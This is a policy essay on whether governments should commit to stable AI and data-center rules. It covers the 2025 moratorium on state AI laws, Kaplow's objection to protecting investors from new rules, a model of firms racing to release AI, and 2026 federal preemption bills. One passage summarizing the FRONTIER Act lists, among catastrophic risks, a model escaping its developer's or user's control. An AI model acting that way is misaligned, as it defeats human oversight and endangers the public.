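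Data centers' requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 soon after the new Ohio terms took effect. Many of the companies had probably asked for power in several places, planning to use only one. A company that has signed a 12-year contract is more exposed to its state government than it was before signing, because it has to keep paying even if the state makes the site less profitable. Anyone who wants states to make firmer promises to data centers could start with these contracts, where both sides could give something up.

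### The share fall of November 5, 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) put the loss at more than $2 trillion and attributed it to fear that Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centers. Analysts quoted in *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, talked mostly about data centers. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028.

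Investors already knew the election result on November 4, and the Nasdaq rose 1.4% that day. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) described relief that the result was clear. Taking the two days together gives a different picture of who lost:

| | November 4 | November 5 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4.2% |
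| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +3.8% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | +2.9% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +0.9% |
| AMD (chips) | +1% | −17% | −16% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −3.1% | −12% | −15% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which own many data centers, were worth more after the two days than before the election, while the companies that sell chips to data centers lost heavily. This pattern fits a fear of slower construction better than a fear that governments would squeeze existing data centers. If the second had been the main fear, the owners would probably have done worse. Some investors thought a slowdown would help the largest companies by easing the demands on their cash and holding back smaller rivals. This evidence is only suggestive, since Amazon and Microsoft have many other businesses and the whole market was up on November 4.

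A one-day move in share prices can show that investors have changed their expectations of future profits, but not whether they dislike the rules' strictness or their unpredictability, because either would reduce profits. It also cannot show whether the public would be worse off. Tobacco shares would fall on news of a smoking ban, and most people would not count that as an argument against the ban.

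It is also hard to say how much politics contributed to the fall. Interest rates had risen, investors already doubted that AI spending would pay off, and the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 500 points on four earlier days since mid-October. The index soon recovered, reaching 25,466 by November 11, slightly above its level on election day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally*, 2026). That day's rise followed strong results from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. On December 4, reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing helped push the index down 2.4% to 24,187, below where the political panic had left it on November 5 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

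### Whether companies are investing too little

The argument for protecting utility investors was that worthwhile plants would go unbuilt without a promise of stable regulation. AI companies do not seem to be holding back on investment. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier.

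The total is rough because the companies report their commitments differently and some of the money has nothing to do with data centers. Most of the total has not been spent yet, but the commitments are binding, and the companies made them while states were passing AI laws and Congress had not decided whether to block those laws. The companies evidently expect AI to be profitable enough to invest in despite considerable uncertainty about the rules.

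They might have committed even more with a firm promise from the government, but nobody can observe how much more. Such a promise is likely to matter more to companies that depend on borrowing. On November 5, the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of about 12.7% of the amount insured. A company that already pays that much to borrow could drop a project because of a small additional risk, while Alphabet probably would not.

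Whether $3 trillion is the right amount for society is a separate question. It may be too little if AI brings large benefits that its developers cannot charge for, such as cheaper medical research. But it may also be too much, because the companies are racing one another, which can make them move faster than is good for everyone else.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers a preliminary model of such a race. Two firms are each developing a model that gets better and safer with time. The first to release it wins a share α of the market, which is more than half. Each firm would like to wait, but knows that the other could go first. In equilibrium they both release at the time t* when leading is just as profitable as following:

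e^(−rt\*) × q(t\*) × α = e^(−rT) × q(T) × (1 − α)

Here q(t) is the quality of the model at time t, r is the rate at which firms discount later profits, and T is when a firm with no rival would release. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), so it approaches a maximum of 1, and r is 10% a year. A firm with no rival waits 2.4 years and releases a model of quality 0.91. With two firms, if the first to release gets 60% of the market, they release after about 0.7 years, at a quality of 0.51. In Qi's example, the harm from a release is the square of the gap between the model's quality and 1, so the harm is about 29 times as large with two firms as with one.

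Qi's model shows how a fairly modest reward for being first can make firms move faster than is best for the public. A government that made investment in such a race safer might speed it up. The model takes the firms' investment as given, so it does not show that they are building too many data centers.

### Kaplow's objection

The most important theoretical case against protecting investors from new rules comes from Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he compared the risk of a change in the law to the risk of a change in the market. Nobody compensates the owner of an old factory when a competitor invents something better, so investors try to judge how long a factory will be useful before they build it. Kaplow argued that they should treat the law the same way. If an activity may turn out to be harmful, a careful investor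 will allow for the chance that the government will restrict it. If the government has promised to protect investors from new restrictions, they have no reason to allow for that chance and will invest too much.

Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example illustrates the same point. Shielding AI investors from any future safety rule would be like promising a levee to people who build on a flood plain, which would encourage more building there.

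For example, a company can spend 100 on a project that will bring in 120 unless the government bans it. The project has a 30% chance of turning out to be dangerous and doing 200 of damage to other people, in which case the government will ban it before it earns anything. The company would bring in 84 on average, which is less than the project's cost, so it rightly decides not to build.

The company can also choose an adaptable design that costs 105. If the danger appears, the company can remove it for another 10 and keep operating. This design gives the company an average profit of 12, and nobody gets hurt. A company that expects the government to act will choose the adaptable design.

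Suppose the government promises to make up any revenue the company loses to new rules. The company earns 120 whatever happens, so it chooses the cheap design, for a profit of 20. The government still bans the project if it is dangerous, and society loses 16 on average. If the government instead promises not to change the rules at all, the dangerous project keeps running, and the average loss is 40. Both promises encourage the investment, but the second is worse because it also allows the damage. An exemption for existing projects would have much the same effect as the second promise.

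Kaplow's argument depends on the government changing the law for good reasons. Suppose the project is harmless, but there is a 30% chance that a government will shut it down because it dislikes the owner. The company again expects only 84 and does not build, but this time society loses a useful project. Investors may have had a similar risk in mind when they sold shares in Elon Musk's companies after the election. Musk had spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republicans, and NPR reported that investors feared Democratic scrutiny of Tesla and SpaceX. Shares in both companies fell by more than 3% on November 4 while the market rose. Some of that scrutiny might be justified, but if a company's treatment depends on its owner's politics, the risk gives it no reason to make its products safer.

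Unpredictable rules can do damage even when the danger is real. Suppose that when the danger appears, the government bans the adaptable design half the time, even if the company has fixed the problem. The company's average revenue after paying for any fix falls to 99, which is less than the 105 it would have to spend. It therefore doesn't build the safe version, because it can't count on a fix to prevent a ban.

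I think these replies narrow Kaplow's objection but don't refute most of it. Investors have a good claim to rules that they can foresee and that apply to everyone, but a much weaker claim to rules that never get stricter.

### Why a safety rule differs from a price cut

When a regulator cuts the price of electricity below its full cost, consumers gain roughly what investors lose. Before the investors built the power plant, the same regulator would have promised not to do this.

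A safety rule protects people who may never have bought anything from the company. Suppose an AI model turns out to be good at helping criminals break into hospital computers, and a new rule makes the developer block that use. The developer loses some revenue and must pay for the safeguards. The public benefits from fewer attacks on hospitals, not from receiving the developer's money. The hospitals had no part in the decision to build the model and no contract in which they could have asked for protection.

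If the government had known about the danger before the developer invested, it would usually have wanted such a rule then too. Its later choice is therefore consistent with its earlier plan, and there is no time inconsistency for a commitment to fix. The rule may discourage some investment, but mainly investment that was profitable only because other people bore part of the cost. In Kydland and Prescott's formula, the effect of losing that investment on social welfare is zero or positive.

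This holds only if the rule prevents more harm than it costs. In Qi's model, a minimum standard for releasing an AI model improves welfare up to a certain level and reduces it beyond that. Voters may favor an excessive standard if a company in another state will pay for it. A rule that costs a developer 10 and prevents 2 of harm takes value from investors for little public benefit, and they would be right to worry about it, even though it is not a pure transfer like a price cut.

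Some of the measures against data centers are also hard to classify. A limit on water use protects neighbors, and ending a sales tax exemption mostly moves money to the state, but Virginia's electricity tax raises money and may also discourage companies from using so much power.

The risks that most resemble a utility's therefore come from state taxes and local decisions about buildings that cannot be moved. The 2025 moratorium would probably not have affected most sales taxes or zoning votes, so it would have done little to protect an investor worried about a data center in Texas.

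## The case for barring new rules: the moratorium on state AI laws

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium worried more about fifty states each writing their own rules for AI models and the products companies build on them than about data centers. Their proposal went through at least five versions in about seven weeks before the Senate rejected it, and some versions would have bound the states much more firmly than others.

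### What the House passed

The House approved the ban on May 22, 2025, as one section of a 1,038-page budget bill that passed by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending got far more attention, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many members wanted the ban itself.

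Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the text, which would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The text defined an automated decision system broadly, as any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, which would probably have included an ordinary credit score.

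The ban spared laws that helped people deploy AI, and also general laws that treated AI like other systems doing a similar job. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, thought that civil rights and consumer protection laws would therefore mostly survive. A state could still have required every hiring test to be fair to disabled applicants, whether the test used software or a paper questionnaire, but it could not have required employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants.

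Even the exemption for general laws was uncertain, because the text joined its conditions with "and." A court reading it literally could have exempted a general law only if the law's main purpose was also to help AI, and hardly any consumer protection law has that purpose. A later Senate version used "or" instead.

The House also exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty, partly so that states could keep prosecuting people who use AI to make sexual images of children. This gave states that wanted to save their AI laws an incentive to replace fines with criminal penalties, which would have left companies with the same rules and harsher punishments.

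### The Senate's "temporary pause"

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a senator can object to anything in such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore attached the ban to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal program that pays states to extend broadband internet.

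By late June the ban had become a ten-year "temporary pause" for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money. Cruz's committee called it "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*.

Joining the pause may have been less voluntary than that. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) found that a state that took any of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could also lose its existing BEAD money. Utah's existing share was $317 million, according to *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo from Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. If the government had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have risked that $317 million to gain less than $4 million. A state that understood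 these terms would probably have declined. But according to Bullock and Arnold, if the Commerce Department withdrew such a state's old money for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have had to accept the pause to get it back.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause could block laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to name child safety laws and laws on a person's voice or likeness among the exemptions. But their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, exempted general laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this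 test, because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They also expected a lot of litigation over what "disproportionate" meant. The R Street Institute, which supported the pause, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the new wording only clarified an exemption that general laws already had.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. In a speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she said Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and that states had passed the laws Congress could not. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote no.

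That vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the pause after the deal collapsed. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) opposes bans on state AI laws, but she attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the reconciliation rules, and doubts that nearly every senator shares her opposition.

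Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the ban, later said it had begun as "a messaging amendment" and he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he said the aim was to get Congress to decide which parts of AI policy belong to the states. This may explain the rough text, but the ban would have been binding law if the Senate had kept it.

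### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. President Trump endorsed the idea the next day (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Some House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers to object, and Congress passed the bill without the ban. The defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, so the ban's supporters would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

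Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed.
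- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had to look at ways to override some state laws.
- White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws.

A president can give orders to federal officials, but not to states, courts or Congress. The task force can sue a state, but a judge decides whether the state's law stands. Without a federal AI statute, it is harder to argue that federal law overrides the state's. An agency can attach new conditions to a grant only where Congress has given it that power. The order reflects these limits by requiring officials to act "consistent with applicable law."

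The order binds investors' opponents only loosely. It also gives investors no rights against the government, because its last section, in wording standard for executive orders, rules out enforceable rights for anyone. If the next president revokes the order, an AI company that relied on it will have no claim.

The grant agreements could be firmer, because each would be a contract between two governments. A state that signed one would promise not to enforce its AI law for as long as it received the grant. The promise would end with the grant, though, and a state with a popular AI law could turn the grant down.

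Threats can also work before anyone carries them out. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills in 2026 because they feared losing broadband money, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for listing the onerous laws. State legislation still kept increasing overall.

### Fifty rulebooks and a Congress that needs time

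Supporters of a moratorium worry most about conflicting state laws. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so it may have to satisfy every state's rules. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025) reports Obernolte's argument that Google has "buildings full of lawyers" to deal with fifty sets of rules, but two people starting a company in a garage do not.

Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law* cites an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute that a California law on automated decisions would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. If ten states passed similar laws and a company had to start from scratch each time, it would pay $200,000. That sum would be trivial for Google but could mean one or two fewer employees at a start-up. The total would probably be lower, because a company can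 reuse much of its work, and the California law applied to larger businesses than Colorado's.

There are also fewer state AI laws than supporters often suggest. State legislators introduced 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. But even a few laws can conflict, and supporters worried as much about future laws as about those already in force. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a conference that companies could manage the differences among state privacy laws because the states had used similar concepts. He doubted that AI laws would be as consistent, and thought that separate state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging," IAPP reported.

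A few days before the House committee released its text, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in *Lawfare* for blocking state AI laws. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee* quotes their argument that a patchwork of "conflicting and costly" state and local rules would weaken the national market for AI and America's position against China. They wanted Congress to preempt state laws with rules of its own or, if it could not agree on any, to adopt a "learning period moratorium."

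A learning period could be useful for a technology that few legislators understand, but the House text did not set up a body to collect evidence, require reports or set a date for a review. It would also have stopped states from trying different rules, which is one way Congress can find out what works.

Obernolte also argued that waiting could make a federal AI law harder to pass. He blamed state legislatures for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. States that have written their own rules "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks," he said, and fight any federal law that would replace them. If Congress waits until twenty states have AI laws, it may face opposition from politicians in all of them.

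This is probably the best argument for acting early, but it covers only one side of the bargaining. Suppose complying with a federal law would cost the AI industry 5, and complying with many different state laws would cost it 8. Without a ban on state laws, the industry saves 3 if Congress replaces them with the federal law, so it has a reason to support one. With a ban, the industry pays nothing until Congress acts, so it is better off if Congress does nothing. Consumer groups might block a weak federal law to keep strong state ones, but under a ban they would accept almost any federal law. Since 41 senators can usually block a bill, whichever side prefers the existing situation has a good chance of preserving it.

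A ban would therefore make the states less resistant to a federal law and the industry more resistant. Alvarez says that technology companies have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules, and that conflicting court rulings pushed Congress to settle the liability of online platforms in the 1990s. A shorter ban would do less to discourage the industry from bargaining, because the state laws would soon return if Congress did nothing.

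Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, signed his state's AI Act in 2024 while warning that the federal government should be handling the matter. In 2025 he supported the moratorium to give Congress time to write "a true 50-state solution," though KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) reported that he too would ideally have liked it to last less than ten years. Supporters often cited him because he had first-hand experience with such a law. He also had a more immediate reason to back the moratorium, because Colorado's legislature had just ended its session without agreeing to amend or delay the Act, which the federal ban would have suspended.

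### "Nothing to fall back on"

Opponents objected first that the ban put nothing in place of the laws it blocked. Tom Kemp, who runs California's privacy agency, told IAPP that there would be "nothing to fall back on." When Congress preempts state law, it usually also sets some federal standard. Obernolte himself had said in February 2025, three months before the House vote, that "we can't preempt something with nothing."

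Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who supported the ban, told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. But the European Union limited its members' freedom by adopting an EU-wide law with obligations for AI companies, whereas the House ban would have limited the states without adding any obligations.

The ban would also have suspended existing protections. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on matters ranging from deepfakes to self-driving cars. The figure came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the ban. The group's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* describes the analysis as preliminary, incomplete and based on the broad language of Cruz's text. The list could therefore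 have missed some affected laws and included others that a court would have left in force.

More detailed lists show how much depended on the reader. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated individual laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium*, summarized the ratings. Senator Cantwell's staff made a separate list, Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Both opposed the ban, and they still disagreed:

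| State law | Haykel: would it fall? | Cantwell: would it fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Likely | Yes |
| Utah's law on disclosing the use of AI | Likely | Yes |
| Texas's data privacy law | Possibly | Only the parts on automated profiling |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Possibly | Possibly |
| New Hampshire's limits on AI in state agencies | Unlikely | Yes |

Haykel thought the New Hampshire law would survive because it did not regulate AI in interstate commerce. Cantwell thought the ban would cover a state's purchase of a commercial AI product. Only a court could have settled such questions, so 200 is best taken as a rough count of the laws at risk.

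The ban could also have stopped laws that did not exist yet. Haykel noted that it would have blocked state safety requirements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). California and New York both adopted such laws later in 2025. Under the House text, neither state could have enforced its law until 2035.

The ban would have lasted ten years, which is a long time in AI. Alvarez points out that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, did not exist a decade before the proposal, and that industry leaders expected AI to match human abilities before the ban would have expired. Congress could have ended the ban early if a new danger appeared, but only by passing a law, and the argument for letting states act was that Congress had trouble passing laws about technology.

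### How stable the rules would have been

The ban would have given investors ten years in which no state could impose new safety or disclosure requirements on AI developers. Bullock and Arnold thought companies could probably sue to hold states to the Senate's version. This made it much firmer than the executive order, which depends on how hard officials try to carry it out.

The ban did not bind Congress, however. Many supporters wanted it because it would give Congress time to write federal rules, so an investor who believed them should have expected the rules to change within a few years. The ban could not easily be both a pause before new rules and a promise that there would be none. If Congress did not use the time well, the public would go a decade without the protections the pause was supposed to make possible.

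The end of the ban would also have brought instability. According to Cantwell's summary, states could still have passed AI laws but not enforced them, so ten years' worth of suspended laws might have taken effect on the day the ban expired. The House text also barred enforcement "during the 10-year period" but did not specify whether a state could later punish a company for what it had done in that time, so a cautious company might have followed some of the suspended laws.

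The ban's limits on taxes and fees were the part most like the promises that utilities receive. It would have blocked taxes and fees that applied only to AI, and because its definition of an AI system included hardware, it might have stopped a state from putting a special tax on AI chips. But it would have left ordinary sales taxes alone. The December order offers data center owners even less. It directs White House advisers not to propose preempting state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure," apart from general permitting reforms.

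So the 2025 ban would have made state AI rules more lax for ten years, but only partly more predictable. If most state AI laws do more harm than good, suspending them is a good idea whether or not it reassures investors. But supporters would then have to defend the ban by showing that the laws are bad, and greater stability isn't evidence of that.

### States that bind themselves

A state can also promise to limit its own rules. In April 2025, a month before the House vote, Montana adopted the first "right to compute" law. Under it, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech, and governments usually fail it.

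Montana's law still allows some regulation. It counts preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centers as compelling interests. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, must also write a risk management policy.

Montana's law fits the theory of commitment better than the federal ban does, because the state would be limiting its own future choices and would gain any investment that the promise attracted. The law also protects the use of physical computers, so it comes closer to covering the assets that investors cannot move.

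But the law binds some parts of Montana's government much more than others. A city that wanted to restrict computing would have to meet the test, but the legislature could repeal the law with an ordinary vote, or pass a specific AI law that courts would probably follow over the older, more general one. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed putting a right to compute into the state constitution instead, which would be much harder to undo because an amendment there needs the approval of three-fifths of each house and two-thirds of the voters.

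The test could make it hard to act on a danger that experts suspect but cannot yet demonstrate. Suppose a city wanted to stop a company from running a model that might help people make biological weapons, and the best available evidence suggested a 5% chance of serious harm. That might be a good reason for caution, but the city would struggle to show that the restriction was "demonstrably necessary." This would be easier to show after someone had used the model to cause harm.

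## Limits on state law in exchange for federal safety duties

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state protections without replacing them. In 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed stopping states from adding certain rules for AI developers in exchange for federal safety duties on the companies that build frontier AI.

In a law like this, the limits on the states would be a commitment against tightening AI rules, and the federal duties would be a commitment against loosening them. Neither would be very firm, since a later Congress could repeal either with an ordinary vote. The duties would be less firm in practice, because a government that dislikes them has easier ways to weaken them than repeal.

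### Floors and ceilings

The federal minimum wage is a floor. Most employers must pay at least that much, and a state can require them to pay more. Federal rules on nutrition labels for packaged food are a ceiling, because a state can't require a different label even if it thinks the federal one leaves out something important.

Suppose a federal law gives AI developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California can still demand a report within 24 hours if the law is a floor, but has to accept 72 hours if it is a ceiling, even with good evidence that this is too long. Developers have to follow the federal rule in both cases, including in states with no AI law, so the ceiling gives them uniform rules without giving the public any additional protection.

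A ceiling can also cover subjects on which Congress has set no rules. The 2025 moratorium was the extreme case. A fair trade would at least set a federal duty on every subject that states could no longer regulate.

### Four proposals from 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations on six AI subjects, from child safety to electricity prices, and asked it to preempt state AI laws. The law firm Proskauer wrote in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* that this "sweeping preemption" could be hard to enact after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against preemption the year before. The administration wanted little from developers in return. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the administration was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and Trump's June executive order made federal reviews of new frontier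 models voluntary.

On June 4, Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They would also have to hire a licensed auditor to check that the plan was good enough and that they were following it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

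On July 23 the two introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers only frontier safety, and its limits on the states are narrower but have no end date.

Senator Cantwell, who had opposed the moratorium, published her own framework on October 7, with principles but no legislative text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, none of which would limit state law. Under the framework, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them.

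| | White House (March) | Obernolte-Trahan draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Cantwell (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | AI laws in general | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | None among its six principles |
| For how long | Left to Congress | Three years | No end date | Does not apply |
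| Federal duties | Mostly voluntary | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Binding standards, audits before release, continuous testing, incident reports |
| Who has them | Does not apply | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Three tiers of frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Who can update them | Congress | Congress, with a federal center licensing the auditors | A new under secretary of commerce, within limits | NIST |
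| After preemption ends | Left to Congress | States can act again and the federal duties continue | It ends only if Congress repeals it | Does not apply |

Preemption under the June draft would end less abruptly than the moratorium. The three-year limit applies only to the section on state laws, so the federal duties would stay in force and become a minimum standard. States could then add stricter rules if these seemed necessary after three years of experience.

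### What the states would give up, and what developers would owe

The June draft would have displaced some state laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the part of another law that covers watermarks for AI content. Both would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which limits preemption to three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk. Under the act, a state could no longer require developers to disclose how they manage such risks, have outsiders check their work, or report safety incidents to the state.

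The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The bill's effect on laws already in force is less clear. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas, and a court could read "new" as exempting older laws. The sponsors apparently intend the clause to cover existing laws too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of law it targets.

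The federal duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a safety report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out.
- A developer that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety plan and follow it. An outside auditor must check every year that it does.
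- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The FRONTIER Act's requirements are stricter than the June draft's for some companies and looser for others. A lab with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have been exempt from the June draft's audits but would need a yearly one under the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would have required a company with $600 million in annual revenue to have the quality of its plan assessed, while the FRONTIER Act would only require it to show that it was following the plan.

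The verifier's test is also looser than it may sound. A plan passes if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Under a literal reading, a verifier could approve a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage if it expected the model to bring $100 billion in benefits.

### A new hazard in the second year

Suppose one of these proposals becomes law in January 2027, and in mid-2028 researchers discover that a widely used model can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply, a capability nobody had tested for.

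Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that was above the computing threshold and posed an imminent danger. The order could take effect as soon as the developer received it. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after reexamining the facts.

This procedure also protects developers. Each order must state what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Developers have more reason to build models they can fix if they know that a fix will end a ban. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore commit the federal government to limits on its own conduct, which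 the 2025 moratorium did not do.

If the danger was serious but not yet imminent, the under secretary could revise the minimum requirements for safety plans, but only after publishing a proposal and taking comments. A state could not demand disclosures or audits. It might still be able to require the missing safeguard, since the bill's list of forbidden subjects doesn't clearly include safeguards, but the developer would probably challenge that requirement in court.

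Suppose the same hazard appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, which could easily happen as developers learn to do more with less computing power. The secretary could not issue an emergency order, because the model would not count as a frontier model. The under secretary could not lower the threshold, because the bill allows only increases. A state could not make the developer report on the risk or submit to an audit, because the limits on the states protect developers of every size. Until Congress changed the law, officials would have to rely on general laws, such as those on negligence, or on limits on who may use the model.

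This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it by letting the under secretary raise or lower the threshold. But as written, the bill would leave some dangerous models covered by neither federal nor state safety duties.

The other proposals would leave different people in charge:

- Under the June draft, the federal center could issue voluntary guidelines, and states could restrict how people used the model. They could not regulate how developers built it until January 2030, about 18 months after the discovery.
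- Under the White House framework, officials could ask the developer to cooperate, but a binding rule on development would probably need a new act of Congress.
- Under Cantwell's framework, NIST could update its standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. States could pass their own laws too, unless Congress added preemption when it turned the principles into a bill. Nobody has decided who could order a developer to withdraw a model that was already on the market.

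### Why supporters would accept the trade

Obernolte and Trahan argue partly from stability, writing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the rules must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities." They think only a law written by both parties can be that durable. That seems right about changes in Congress, since a party is less likely to repeal a law that many of its own members voted for.

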